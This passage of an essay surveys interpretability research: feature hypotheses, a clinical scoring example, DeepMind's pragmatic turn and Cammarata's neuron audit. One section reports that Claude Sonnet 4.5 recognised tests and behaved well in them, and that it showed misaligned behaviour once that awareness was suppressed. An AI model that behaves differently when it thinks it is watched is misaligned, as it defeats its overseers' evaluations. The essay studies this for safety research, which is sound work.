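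*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions the plan to list all of a network's features and check whether each is safe. Its author notes in the discussion that a network might work mainly with features that are real but very hard to understand, or that features might be the wrong way to think about the network. An explainer model could then produce a fluent label for every feature and still miss what the network does with them.

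Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, raise a different worry. To make a large model understandable, researchers replace it with something simpler, such as a set of features or a graph, and the concepts in this replacement often come from the researchers. Pafla and colleagues contrast this with a clinic that uses a score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day:

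score = 1 × (abnormal ECG) + 1 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (over 65) − 1 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

A patient needs a score of at least 2. Someone over 65 with an abnormal ECG might score 1.5. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, the score rises to 2.5 and everyone can see why. A chatbot asked about the same patient gives sensible reasons for its recommendation, but nobody can tell how the recommendation would change if one of those reasons changed.

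This is a reasonable standard for an explanation in words, and some of the earlier explanations meet it. "Texas" is the researchers' name for a group of features, but the swap with California showed what those features do. Borrowed words are more of a problem when they have implications that nobody has tested. "Believes" may be one of these words when an activation verbaliser uses it to describe a model.

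Lindsey and colleagues report finding a readable account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That estimate reflects their own judgement of when a graph gave satisfying insight, and it covers only short prompts and one model. It also doesn't show why the other attempts failed. Some probably failed because the tools left attention patterns unexplained. In other cases, the model's computation may have no short description. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic suggesting that much of what networks contain could be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

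### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", which are concrete tests on today's models, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

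Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour in this model, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8 per cent of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than sparse autoencoders. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the head of the DeepMind team, uses the same case to argue for trying simple methods first.

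The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how few features they needed and how closely they could rebuild an activation. It found these numbers hard to interpret, and learned more quickly after moving to proxy tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

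Several of the obstacles that the team lists would remain even with unlimited labour. Dictionary methods such as autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Networks compensate when an experimenter disables a part, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Models also increasingly work through long exchanges and tool calls, which involve much more than a single pass through the network. An agent can run more experiments, but they will be subject to the same errors.

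Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal the same month. He argued that understanding a mechanism helps most when competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is scheming or that it is not. He also expects that if people understand why a method works, it will keep working on future models or at least fail with some warning. A commenter in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries rarely start from a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the impact of their theories. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

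Understanding the machine and improving the metric are less opposed than *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, suggests when it tells researchers to commit to one or the other. DeepMind's team accepts any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, including predictions about interventions, and a full account of the ABA circuit would have to make such predictions anyway. The team also says it can't rule out success for the ambitious approach and doesn't want that work to stop. The disagreement is over how many people should work on the ambitious approach, which depends on whether the obstacles are permanent.

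### Are most neurons legible after all?

Nick Cammarata disputed one of those obstacles in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He works at Goodfire and was one of the researchers who used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023. Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence that led many in the field to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

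Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He reinterprets it as a detector of V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Another neuron, in a frontier language model, mostly responded to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Cammarata's explanation that the addresses, once decoded, also contained "pr" words.

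Where a neuron does respond to different things, Cammarata usually sees that its range grew through a series of related extensions, which he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first responded to "iy", then also to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata's essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, which found that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" had one main job. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative. About 7 per cent more had two related jobs, and the audit left 2 to 4 per cent unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He adds that each neuron someone explains narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, so understanding compounds, and he speculates that this may be most of what interpretability needs. If so, cheap labelling by language models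 would be far more valuable than it has seemed so far.

Set beside the 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023, 90 per cent looks like a revolution. *I Can See Everything* warns that the two figures are not comparable. They come from different models, to begin with. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison: working with modern AI tools, Cammarata estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Chance in the sampling hardly matters here, since the standard error is

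√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

The standard for "one main meaning" matters much more. The 2023 study tested whether a model could predict a neuron's activations from its label, which is harder than finding a theme its examples share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda thinks Cammarata defines the term too loosely, and Nanda still sees several meanings in some of the examples. He calls the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

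An imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two things, so a unifying label needs to support predictions that could fail. "V-shaped" is a good label because it correctly excludes the snail's shell, while "things that grew out of 'iy'" is a poor one because nobody could have used it to predict "do it yourself". The companion paper, which Cammarata has promised but not yet published, could settle much of this by testing labels on text that wasn't used to write them. Also auditing a network with random weights would show how much of the 90 per cent reflects learning.

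Independent work gives Cammarata some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do, and they used these neurons to trace circuits. Researchers may therefore be able to study the network's own neurons without first training an autoencoder. A sparse description has few active neurons, but those neurons could still be hard to understand.

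Even perfect labels for individual neurons wouldn't explain what neurons do in combination. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world only when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and even more groups of three. Most pairs surely do nothing special, but a list of labels doesn't show which ones do. The audit figures also concern neurons, whereas attention heads do the comparing and copying in the ABA task, so a complete dictionary of neurons could leave out the step that finds the rule.
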